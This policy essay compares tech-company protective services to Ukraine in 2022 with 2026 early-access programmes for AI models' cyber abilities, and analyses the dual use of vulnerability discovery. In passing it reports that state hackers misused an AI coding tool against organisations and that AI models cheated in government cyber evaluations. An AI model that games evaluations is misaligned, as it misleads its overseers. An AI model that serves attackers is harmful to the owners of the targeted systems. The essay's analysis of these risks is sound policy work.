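# Limits of wartime protective services as a precedent for early AI cyber access

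## What companies supplied to Ukraine and what AI developers now offer

Early AI cyber access lets chosen organisations or states use an AI model's strongest cyber abilities before or beyond its general release. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI developers, began granting it in 2026, when their newest models had become good at finding flaws in software. Attackers can use this skill as well as the people who repair the flaws, so both companies chose who would get it first. Most early recipients were other companies. Governments mostly came later: NATO, several European cyber agencies and, from September 2026, Ukraine.

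After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American and European technology companies protected Ukrainian networks, moved government data abroad and passed on warnings of attacks. Most of this help consisted of protective services, meaning services that a company runs to keep a customer's systems working or safe. It is a possible precedent for how AI developers should choose states for early cyber access.

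### What companies supplied from 2022

Beecroft (2022), in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, interviewed staff of Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and BAE Systems, along with a British and a Ukrainian official, and mapped who had done what in the first eight months. His map covers only what the participants were willing to discuss. The companies' share of it, with Microsoft's work on malware added, looks roughly like this:

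| Service | Main suppliers | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic filtering and other network protection, run from abroad | Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Bitdefender, ESET, Sophos | Ukrainian users, often free of charge |
| Cloud migration: moving data and services from servers in Ukraine to data centres abroad | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google | Government agencies, state-owned enterprises, private firms |
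| Malware detection | Microsoft and the antivirus firms | Ministries, banks and anyone in Ukraine running the software |
| Threat warnings | The same security vendors | Ukrainian partner organisations |
| Connectivity | SpaceX, with its Starlink satellite terminals | Civilian and military users |

Governments did some of the work themselves and paid for part of the rest. Britain's foreign ministry, for instance, funded commercial security firms, and Ukrainian agencies set the firms' tasks. According to *Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict* (Pell, 2022), much of the cloud migration went through Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and some 90 digital officers across the government. The same ministry now deals with OpenAI.

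### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For 27 years, OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, had a vulnerability that let a stranger crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. This example and the next two come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the people who could fix it do not know about it. A flaw in FFmpeg, video software used in many other programs, remained a zero-day for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

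An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that makes use of a vulnerability. Anthropic's model built one that combines several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that CERT Polska, Poland's cyber incident team, found six flaws with the help of OpenAI's models, and that MikroTik, a maker of network equipment, then released patches (software changes that remove vulnerabilities).

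In a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, the attacker floods a site or network with traffic from many machines until it fails, which doesn't require a vulnerability in the target. For example, the attacker might make thousands of hijacked home routers request a ministry's home page at the same moment.

Something is dual-use if it can serve both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer may type before writing a patch and an intruder may type about someone else's code.

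Anthropic and OpenAI give hosted access to their strongest cyber models, which means that recipients send requests to a model on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The companies do not hand over the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A recipient who had the weights could keep running the model on its own computers even if the developer went bankrupt.

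### How the two AI programmes grew

OpenAI was the first to act, opening a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. People who establish who they are and what they do face fewer obstacles when they ask a model for security work. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, including Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare. Two government bodies that test AI models, one American and one British, had access to a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate it. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI was also demonstrating the model to US federal defenders that month and briefing allies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New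 Zealand.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 around Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, were among the organisations that received access.

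Anthropic chose the June group by looking for organisations whose code many others rely on, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This matters for the comparison with Ukraine because the criterion measures how much damage broken software would do, and is of little use for deciding which state deserves help. A country under heavy attack could fail to meet it because few people elsewhere run its software.

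Demand was still intense. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and argues that two AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the best tools. The US government can also intervene, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models.

Both programmes had changed by the end of 2026. OpenAI launched a wider cyber programme, Daybreak, in May, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) notes, and now runs Trusted Access for Cyber through it. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers: Blue for common defensive work, and Red for more sensitive work using specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in early September and promised $1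 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with the United States. By late November, OpenAI had a separate application route for governments and limited its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, to Red-tier organisations that pass a further approval.

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic had been running the Cyber Verification Program for vetted security professionals. In October it reorganised the program into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and Glasswing members are moving into the top one, Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, this tier is for authorised, high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application for it with the US government. Most operators of critical infrastructure belong in the lowest tier, Defense Access.

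A number of states now receive this kind of help. Zorz lists NATO's communications agency, the French agency ANSSI, national agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. The NATO agency has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month. In early work, ENISA and the EU's incident team reviewed 27 software projects with several developers' models, and the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. But checking, disclosing and patching flaws is slower than finding them, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October, when it announced a broader "Cyber Mission", that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

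Amazon, Cisco, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft all supplied Ukraine in 2022, and all five received early access to AI models from Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026. A state can therefore benefit from these models without having access itself if a company that already protects it uses them to repair its own products. Any case for giving a government direct access has to be based on what the government could do beyond those repairs.

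### The argument from precedent

Someone who thinks the Ukraine years settle the matter could reason as follows:

1. In 2022 technology companies chose a side. They defended Ukraine's networks against Russia.
2. They acted fast, often within hours or days.
3. Their help went to defenders and made attacks less harmful.
4. They kept control of what they supplied, because it ran on their machines or depended on their updates.
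5. Early AI cyber access is help of the same kind: the developer picks the recipient, can open access quickly, permits defensive work and keeps the model on servers under its control.
6. So AI developers can choose states for early access as those companies chose Ukraine.

This argument is reasonable, and much of what it assumes about 2022 is true. The evidence is strongest on how quickly companies acted. Hours before Russian tanks crossed the border, Microsoft found Foxblade, malware that wipes data from computers, aimed at Ukrainian ministries and financial institutions. Microsoft updated its virus detection and alerted the White House, which helped the company warn other countries. On several later occasions, in Pell's account, Microsoft wrote new detection signatures (patterns that security software uses to recognise malware) within a few hours and sent them to devices across Ukraine.

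The companies' control over their services is also well documented. Ukraine passed special legal measures so that Microsoft could change a setting in its security software remotely, without sending an administrator to each machine in a war zone. Cloudflare set up its local servers to become useless if they lost their connection.

A company that helped Ukraine in 2022 was acting in line with its own government and most of its customers, so the claim that companies chose a side needs qualification. Kyiv asked for help, and the political groundwork was in place in Western capitals before the large commercial effort took shape. Beecroft found that the American companies generally did not want to take positions on world politics and preferred to talk about protecting users and networks. They were motivated by reputation, the chance to show what their products could do, and a sincere wish to protect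 civilian targets. That experience offers much less guidance to an AI developer that has to choose between two friendly states, or whose government objects to its choice.

How much the help achieved is also in dispute. Ukrainian officials called it vital, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought the defence might be the most effective in the history of cyber conflict. Some scholars attribute Russia's modest results to poor preparation, the general limits of cyber attacks, or Moscow's wish to keep Ukrainian networks intact for spying. Microsoft's own reports make up much of the public record, and a dozen experts interviewed by the news site CyberScoop criticised its June 2022 report for lack of evidence. It seems safe to say that the help reduced harm, but nobody has shown by how much. The people Beecroft interviewed regarded the whole effort as an exceptional response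 to unusual circumstances.

Even if every statement about 2022 is true, the conclusion still depends on the claim that early AI cyber access is the same kind of help, and nothing that happened in Ukraine can establish that. There are real similarities. Access is hosted, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it when it sees a breach of its policies. Anthropic also forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier. But its middle tier, Red Team Access, expressly allows approved teams to write exploits and offensive tools, because testing a system properly means attacking it. That work is defensive because the system's owner consents to it, but the same exploit would run just as well against a system whose owner had not agreed.

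Five properties determine how closely the wartime services resemble early access to AI cyber capabilities. One is whether the help is useful only for defense. A filter that absorbs a DDoS attack on a ministry in Kyiv is little help in attacking Moscow, but anyone who knows about an unpatched flaw in widely used software could use it to break in. The contrast is imperfect, because Microsoft also mapped which devices still lacked patches, and Starlink served soldiers as well as civilians.

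Filtering ends when the supplier stops it, but a state that loses access to an AI model may keep the vulnerabilities, exploits and know-how it gained while it had access. States that no developer chose may also copy the ability itself. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, choosing recipients does little more than delay other states' access to the ability.

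Supplier oversight concerns what the company can see. Cloudflare watches the traffic it filters, while an AI developer can watch requests and answers but may never learn what a ministry did with a flaw the model found. The last property is legal treatment. Export controls and the law of armed conflict may treat a company that shields a state's websites differently from one that supplies a state at war with the means to find ways into other people's computers.

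## How wartime protective services worked and how far they were defensive

Whether a service is useful only for defence depends largely on what it gives the recipient. When Cloudflare filters a ministry's traffic, the ministry gets little more than a website that stays online. A cloud account gives a ministry computers that can run whatever software it likes, and a satellite terminal gives an army unit a link that can carry any order. Accounts of the help Ukraine received in 2022 tend to group these services together, despite the differences in what else recipients could do with them.

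### DDoS filtering

A visitor's browser normally looks up the address of the ministry's website and connects directly to the ministry's server. To use a filter, the ministry changes the site's public address record to point to the provider's machines, which then receive every request first. Google's free filter, Project Shield, is a reverse proxy, meaning a server that receives and answers requests on behalf of the site's own server. According to Google News Initiative's *Project Shield*, it also stores parts of the site, which reduces the load on the site's own server.

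The provider then has to sort the traffic. Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* explains that the company's systems sample the traffic and check where it comes from, how fast it arrives, which page and browser each request names, and how often the customer's server returns errors. They drop whatever matches an attack pattern and pass on the rest. Cloudflare's *What is DDoS mitigation?* adds that a good filter also changes its rules as the attack changes. Telling an attack from a rush of real visitors is the hard part, and a ministry in a country at war could easily have both at the same time.

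The DDoS attack of 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion, shows why the filter has to sit outside the ministry. ITPro's *Ukrainian Ministry of Defence hit by DDoS attack* reported that it hit Ukraine's defence ministry and several banks, and that the ministry's website was unreachable for most of the afternoon. Interfax-Ukraine's *DDoS attack on banks, govt websites of Ukraine on Feb 15* reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, called it the largest in the country's history and said it cost millions of dollars.

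The American network monitoring company NETSCOUT put the campaign's peak at about 5.3 gigabits per second (Gbps) in *The Anatomy of the DDoS Attack Campaign Targeting Organizations in Ukraine* (2022). The largest attack reported anywhere in 2021 was about 650 times bigger. Fedorov may still have been right about the record, but the price is hard to believe, because NETSCOUT's *DDoS Threat Landscape* (2022) found that most of the early attacks could have been launched with the free trials that DDoS-for-hire sites offer new customers.

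Suppose that a ministry has a 1 Gbps internet line and that its real visitors use 0.05 Gbps of it. Both figures are assumptions, and the 5.3 Gbps peak may have hit a bank rather than the defence ministry. The sums then go like this:

1. On a normal day the line is 5% full.
2. During the attack, 5.35 Gbps arrives at a line that can carry 1 Gbps. The telecom operator's equipment discards what doesn't fit, whoever sent it, so only about 19% gets through. Real visitors lose four out of every five packets (the small units in which data travels), and for them the site is down.
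3. A filtering machine inside the ministry can't help, because the loss happens before the traffic reaches the building.
4. With an outside filter, the flood goes to the provider. NETSCOUT saw attacking machines in six countries, among them Portugal and New Zealand. If each country sent an equal share (another assumption), the provider would meet about 0.9 Gbps in each and could drop it there.
5. The provider forwards the 0.05 Gbps from real visitors, and the ministry's line is 5% full again.

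The ministry also has to refuse direct connections, or an attacker who knows the server's real address can simply go round the filter.

A 10 Gbps line could have carried this flood, but not the largest attack that NETSCOUT saw on Ukraine that month, which reached 132 Gbps. A wide line also does not stop an attack that exhausts the server. The February campaign sent up to 1.2 million connection requests a second, and Ukraine's communications security service said that some attacks had succeeded at around 600,000 packets a second. Large providers have capacity to spare. Cloudflare (2026) reports a current capacity of 500,000 Gbps across more than 330 cities. Its capacity was smaller in 2022, but still far greater than the size of any attack on Ukraine.

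*Internet traffic patterns in Ukraine since February 21, 2022* (Graham-Cumming, 2022) describes a large DDoS attack on 23 February that clogged a telecom company's connection to Cloudflare's data centre in Kyiv. Cloudflare's systems automatically moved the traffic to other networks. Automation matters because most of the attacks NETSCOUT observed lasted five minutes or less, which is too short for a person to read an alert and respond.

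By late 2022, Cloudflare was protecting about 130 Ukrainian domains free of charge for more than 50 agencies and companies. *The latest on attacks, traffic patterns and cyber protection in Ukraine* (Starzak, 2022) reports that on several occasions that autumn, DDoS traffic made up over 80% of traffic to sites with Ukraine's .ua ending.

The provider owns and runs all of this machinery. The recipient has access only to a settings page and some records of blocked traffic. It can use these to turn visitors away from its own site, and it might learn the addresses of some hijacked routers, but it can't direct the provider's capacity against anyone else. A filter could protect a page where volunteers organise attacks on Russia, but it wouldn't give them any new means of attack.

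### Cloud migration

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required the government to keep most of its data on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February. On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London, and they handwrote a list of the data to save first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022), the list included the population register, land ownership, tax and bank records, education registries and anti-corruption databases.

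Amazon then flew rugged, suitcase-sized storage units from Dublin to Kraków, and Ukrainians took them over the border. The lunch was on a Thursday and the first units were in place by early Sunday, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022). Each unit held up to 80 terabytes of encrypted data. Much of the data left Ukraine over secure networks, while the loaded units went back to Amazon, which moved their contents to data centres abroad.

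Carrying large amounts of data in luggage is faster than uploading them. Over an assumed 1 Gbps line with no other traffic, one full unit would take more than seven days to upload, and the 10 million gigabytes that Amazon had moved by the end of 2022 would take about two and a half years.

A copy of a register backs up the data, but for a service to survive the loss of its building, its software must also run abroad, which takes more work. PrivatBank, which serves about 40% of Ukrainians, moved 270 applications and the contents of 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), the report that CyberScoop's experts criticised for thin evidence, describes a similar effort covering 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Microsoft provided $107 million of technology services for that effort for free.

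Moving the data abroad protected it from missile strikes like the early Russian attack that targeted a government data centre. It also took the data off the local networks that Russia was targeting with wiper malware such as Foxblade. Protection from cyberattacks is less complete, since an intruder with an administrator's password can delete files just as easily wherever they are stored.

The cloud company runs the buildings and hardware, while the recipient keeps its data on rented computers and chooses the software. A land registry stored there threatens nobody and makes it harder for an occupier to give away people's homes. But the same account could hold a database of targets or run a program that searches foreign networks for weak points. Microsoft wrote that the move to the cloud had sustained Ukraine's "civil and military operations". These other uses count only mildly against calling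 cloud hosting purely defensive, because servers are easy to rent and a state that wants to launch an attack has other places to do it from.

### Malware detection and warning

Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, runs on customers' machines and reports suspicious activity to the company. Microsoft said in 2022 that it was receiving 24 trillion signals a day from devices and cloud services worldwide. When analysts identify a new threat, they write a signature for it, which the company sends to every machine running Defender. The signature helps customers who are attacked later more than those attacked first.

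Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the company added a signature for Foxblade to Defender less than three hours after the malware was discovered. Foxblade's makers had aimed it at 19 government bodies and infrastructure operators. In March, machine learning models in Microsoft's cloud blocked a wiper at a shipping company in Lviv the first time it appeared, without human intervention.

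The setting that Microsoft switched on remotely across Ukraine works without malware signatures. It stops unapproved programs from changing files in protected folders, and a wiper has to change files to do its damage.

The recipient gets Defender, an antivirus program that Microsoft keeps updated. Attackers can test their malware against antivirus programs to see whether it gets through, but Defender comes with Windows, so it gave Ukraine nothing that Russia lacked.

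Warnings to officials can be used for attack as well as defence. According to Beecroft, the threat intelligence that companies and governments shared with Ukraine covered signs of attack, the attackers' methods and broader strategic assessments. If a warning gave the address of a server from which a Russian unit controls its malware, a ministry could block that address, but a Ukrainian military hacker could also use it to try to break into the server.

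Microsoft warned of attacks on Ukrainian military institutions and manufacturers as well as civilian targets, and it shared information with NATO and American officials. Public accounts describe only defensive uses of the warnings. But Microsoft had no technical means of stopping someone who had read a warning from using it to plan an attack.

Microsoft also gave Kyiv a list of devices on Ukrainian networks that still lacked patches for known vulnerabilities. It found them by mapping the networks with technology from RiskIQ, a company it had bought. Defenders supported by CERT-UA, Ukraine's cyber incident team, used the list to decide what to fix. Of everything Microsoft supplied, this list comes closest to AI vulnerability discovery. A similar list for Russian networks would show attackers where they could break in.

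This help stayed defensive in practice because Microsoft did the mapping and gave Kyiv the results for Ukrainian machines. The vulnerabilities were also already public, so the list showed where old flaws remained but revealed no new ones. By contrast, a state with early AI cyber access does the searching itself, chooses what to search within the developer's rules, and may find a zero-day in software that runs in dozens of countries.

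### Starlink

Starlink is a communications network, so it fits the definition of a protective service only loosely, in that it kept Ukrainians connected when other links failed. A dish on the ground exchanges data with a satellite overhead, which connects it to the rest of the internet. The recipient has the dish, but SpaceX runs the satellites and decides where dishes will work, so the dish is useless without the company's cooperation.

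In early March 2022, Graham-Cumming noted the first Starlink traffic from Ukraine, which was tiny. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) describes the service as carrying secure civilian and military communications after Ukraine had lost much of its own infrastructure. Its funding also came from both civilian and military sources. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) mentions private donations, a contract with an American foreign aid agency and, from 2023, Pentagon funding.

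Ukrainian forces then also used Starlink to send back video from drones, direct artillery, and steer explosive sea drones they had built. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon. She accepted its use for military communications but objected to its use for controlling attack drones. She said SpaceX had taken steps to limit this, but did not say what they were.

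The best-known dispute is about Crimea. In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their Starlink connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account accordingly. According to SBS, citing CNN's report on the book, Musk had spoken with senior Russian officials and feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor".

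In the corrected version, Musk refused to extend a service; he did not cut off an attack in progress. In both versions, a private supplier decided whether a military operation would have the link it needed.

A second dispute concerns Kherson, the southern region where Ukraine was retaking territory in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Musk had instructed a senior engineer to shut off coverage around the town of Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Staff reportedly deactivated more than 100 terminals. Ukrainian troops lost drone feeds and targeting support for long-range artillery, and the encirclement failed. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*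 attributes the order to Musk's fear of nuclear escalation.

Particle's *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive* notes that SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. Because three unnamed sources gave a detailed account that the company denies, the story should be taken seriously but not treated as settled.

Nobody disputes that Ukrainian forces used Starlink in attacks while SpaceX was running the network. This weakens the argument that providers can keep AI help defensive by hosting the service themselves. Hosting let SpaceX cut off service in a given place, but it didn't let the company carry a soldier's call for an ambulance while refusing the same soldier's artillery coordinates.

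Some suppliers could turn off only the dangerous parts of a service. Soon after the invasion, Google (2022) disabled live traffic in its Ukrainian maps, along with the feature that shows how busy a place is, to protect people on the ground. It could leave the rest of the map working because these were separate features. An AI developer can also refuse particular requests, which gives it more precise control than SpaceX had, but a request to find vulnerabilities is itself dual-use.

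### Was the help defensive?

All of the wartime services were defensive in one sense, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and whatever Ukraine did with the help, including shelling the invading army, was part of defending the country. That point is morally and politically sound, but it is a poor guide to what a company should hand over, because artillery shells for Ukraine would also count as defensive.

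For the comparison with AI, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of how much the help increases the recipient's ability to harm other people or their computers. Filtering and malware signatures add almost nothing to that ability. DFRLab's *A Parallel Terrain* points out that Russia's attacks ran largely through private infrastructure, so these defenses also protected the suppliers' own products. For example, stopping a wiper on Windows machines protects Windows as well as Ukraine.

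Filtering frees resources for fighting, since a ministry that isn't rebuilding its servers can spend the money on drones. All other help does the same, including blankets and generators, so if this effect made filtering offensive, no help to a country at war would count as defensive.

Almost any general tool can support an attack, so that possibility alone isn't enough to put cloud hosting and Starlink in the same group. They differ in how easily Ukraine could have replaced them. It could have rented computers from many companies, but it had no comparable replacement for Starlink at the front, which is why a decision about Starlink coverage could affect an operation.

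By this measure, the contrast between wartime help and early AI cyber access is strong for DDoS filtering, malware signatures and backups of public registers. It is weaker for general cloud hosting, and weaker still for threat intelligence and maps of unpatched devices, because a recipient can act on that knowledge without asking the supplier. It is weakest for Starlink, the only one of these services shown to have been used in attacks.

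SpaceX is therefore a more useful precedent for an AI developer than Cloudflare, though the comparison still somewhat understates the developer's potential role in an attack. Starlink carried commands to drones that Ukrainians had designed, built and armed, whereas a model with strong cyber abilities can both find the vulnerability and write the exploit.

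## How AI vulnerability discovery serves both repair and attack

Repairing a program and breaking into it both start with finding a flaw and confirming that it is real. The choice between repair and attack then depends largely on who else runs the software.

### From code to patch

In general terms, a defender's work goes like this:

1. Choose what to examine: a program's source code, a finished program, or a whole network.
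2. Search it. Older tools feed a program vast numbers of inputs and wait for something to break. A model can also read the code and reason about what its writers overlooked.
3. Confirm that the flaw is real by reproducing it. Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) already receive a flood of poor AI-written reports.
4. Rank the flaw by how much damage an attacker could do with it.
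5. Tell the maintainers, unless the finder maintains the software.
6. Write a patch, and test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
7. Release the patch and wait for everyone who runs the software to install it.

An attacker follows the same first four steps, then builds an exploit instead of telling the maintainers. This happens in practice. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that in 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

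Repair and attack overlap, because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw matters. Mythos Preview built one for wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's website, and so run a fake site that looked genuine. Until the maintainers patched the flaw, anyone with a copy of the exploit could have used it to attack.

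Anthropic has published counts for most of these steps from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May 2026 the serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical, had got this far:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model itself | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by six outside security firms | 1,752 |
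| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers without checking, at the maintainers' request, so that row isn't strictly a subset of the one above it. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, although the checkers lowered the severity ratings of many. If the rest hold up at the same rates, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

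Only 14% of those reported flaws had a patch. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance puts the share at about 6%, or 97 of 1,596. Anthropic said this was partly because many reports were recent, and the software industry's convention allows 90 days before a finder discloses a flaw publicly. It also said that some maintainers patch without announcing it. But it conceded that several maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

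Attackers would get through the process in that table much faster, because they need only one usable flaw in the right program. They don't have to check 1,752 flaws, agree on their severity or wait for a volunteer to have time.

### Whose software has the flaw

Suppose a ministry has written its own website for land records, and a model finds a flaw in it that lets any visitor read other people's files. Nobody else runs this code, so the ministry can't use the flaw to attack anyone and gains nothing by leaving it unpatched. It can write the patch the same day without asking anyone's permission. Russia would want to know about the flaw, which gives the ministry another reason to fix it.

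Owners seem to fix their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool built on its public models, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says patching was faster than in open-source software because these companies were repairing code they controlled.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, found a flaw in how Windows shares files. It built an exploit called EternalBlue and reportedly used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In June, Russian military hackers used it to help spread NotPetya, destructive malware aimed at Ukraine that also crippled companies around the world. Installing the patch blocked EternalBlue, but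 NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords.

A Ukrainian ministry would be in the NSA's position if an AI model found it a new Windows flaw. If the ministry told Microsoft, the patch would protect Russian ministries as well as Ukrainian ones. If it kept the flaw secret, it would have a possible way into Russian computers, but its own would stay exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. It would be best off patching only its own computers, but it can't, because Microsoft writes the patches for Windows and sends them to everyone. On its own, the ministry could at most switch off the faulty feature, if its staff could work without it.

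A rule that recipients may scan only their own systems is weaker than it sounds. A ministry owns its computers, but most of the software on them belongs to others and is also used in Moscow. Scanning the ministry's own network in good faith can therefore reveal flaws that could be used to attack other networks.

### How states decide whether to disclose

In the United States a committee makes this choice. It works under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, and which applies when a government agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known:

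1. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other members. They include the CIA, the Pentagon and the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury.
2. Members have five working days to say whether they have a stake in the decision.
3. They weigh how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. Against that they set its value for spying, policing or military operations.
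4. If they can't agree, they vote. They look again each year at whatever they have kept.

The process formally favors disclosure, and the NSA said in 2015 that it had released more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that went through its internal review. But the charter has a gap that matters for allies. If a foreign partner shares a flaw on condition of secrecy, that agreement can limit what the US government discloses.

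The pace is a bigger difficulty. The US government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, the first year for which it published a figure. Anthropic's scan of open-source software was on course to find about a hundred times as many serious ones. No committee can debate thousands of flaws one by one, so a state that searches with AI will in practice follow whatever default it has set. Most flaws get fixed if the default is to report them, but if the default is to hold each one until someone has reviewed it, the state builds up a stockpile without fully deciding to.

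Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Companies may not disclose unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker, and they may not normally publish the details before a patch is ready. Beijing says the rule is meant to get flaws fixed in an orderly way, which is partly fair, since it also requires companies to fix them. Western analysts worry that Chinese intelligence sees the reports before the flaws are fixed. Foreign companies that sell in China may also have to comply. If so, a flaw that one of them finds with an American AI model could reach the Chinese government before the company's customers have a patch.

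The American process covers only flaws that American agencies hold, so it doesn't apply to flaws that Ukraine's digital ministry finds with an American company's model. A developer that wants such flaws reported has to make reporting a condition of access and check that recipients comply, as part of vetting and monitoring them.

### What the models can do

The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Most found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148.

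These large numbers come from people who know their own code, but not from a controlled experiment. The partners did their own counting, and Mozilla's comparison changed the browser version along with the model. Anthropic also doesn't say what share of the 10,000 has been patched. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking for trust in place of details. Anthropic answers that details would help attackers until the patches are widely installed. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a particular flaw, but a poor one to withhold a count of how many the partners have fixed.

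Schneier also rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. But finding flaws is only part of an attack, and Mythos stood out in carrying attacks through. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many connected steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one range, and the other simulated an industrial control system that no model had beaten before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges.

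Such scores could be too low because, according to AISI, models do better when testers let them use more computing power. A test that caps computing power therefore understates what a well-funded state could get out of the same model. But AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to read the record of a run before trusting its score.

Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government computers as part of Glasswing. An unnamed official said the model found vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Earlier in June, Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified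 systems", citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA declined to comment.

The two versions differ on the most important point. Neither is strong evidence, since one comes from an anonymous official and the other is second-hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, favours the official's version and stresses that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider got in. It seems reasonable to conclude that the model quickly found flaws in networks that skilled people guard closely, but how many of those flaws it could have exploited remains an open question.

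Who learned of those flaws also matters to a developer considering access for states. General Rudd's two organisations defend American networks and break into foreign ones. Public accounts don't describe what kind of flaws they were, but if some were in commercial products, the same people now know of weaknesses in other countries' systems, and whether anyone gets a patch depends on the committee.

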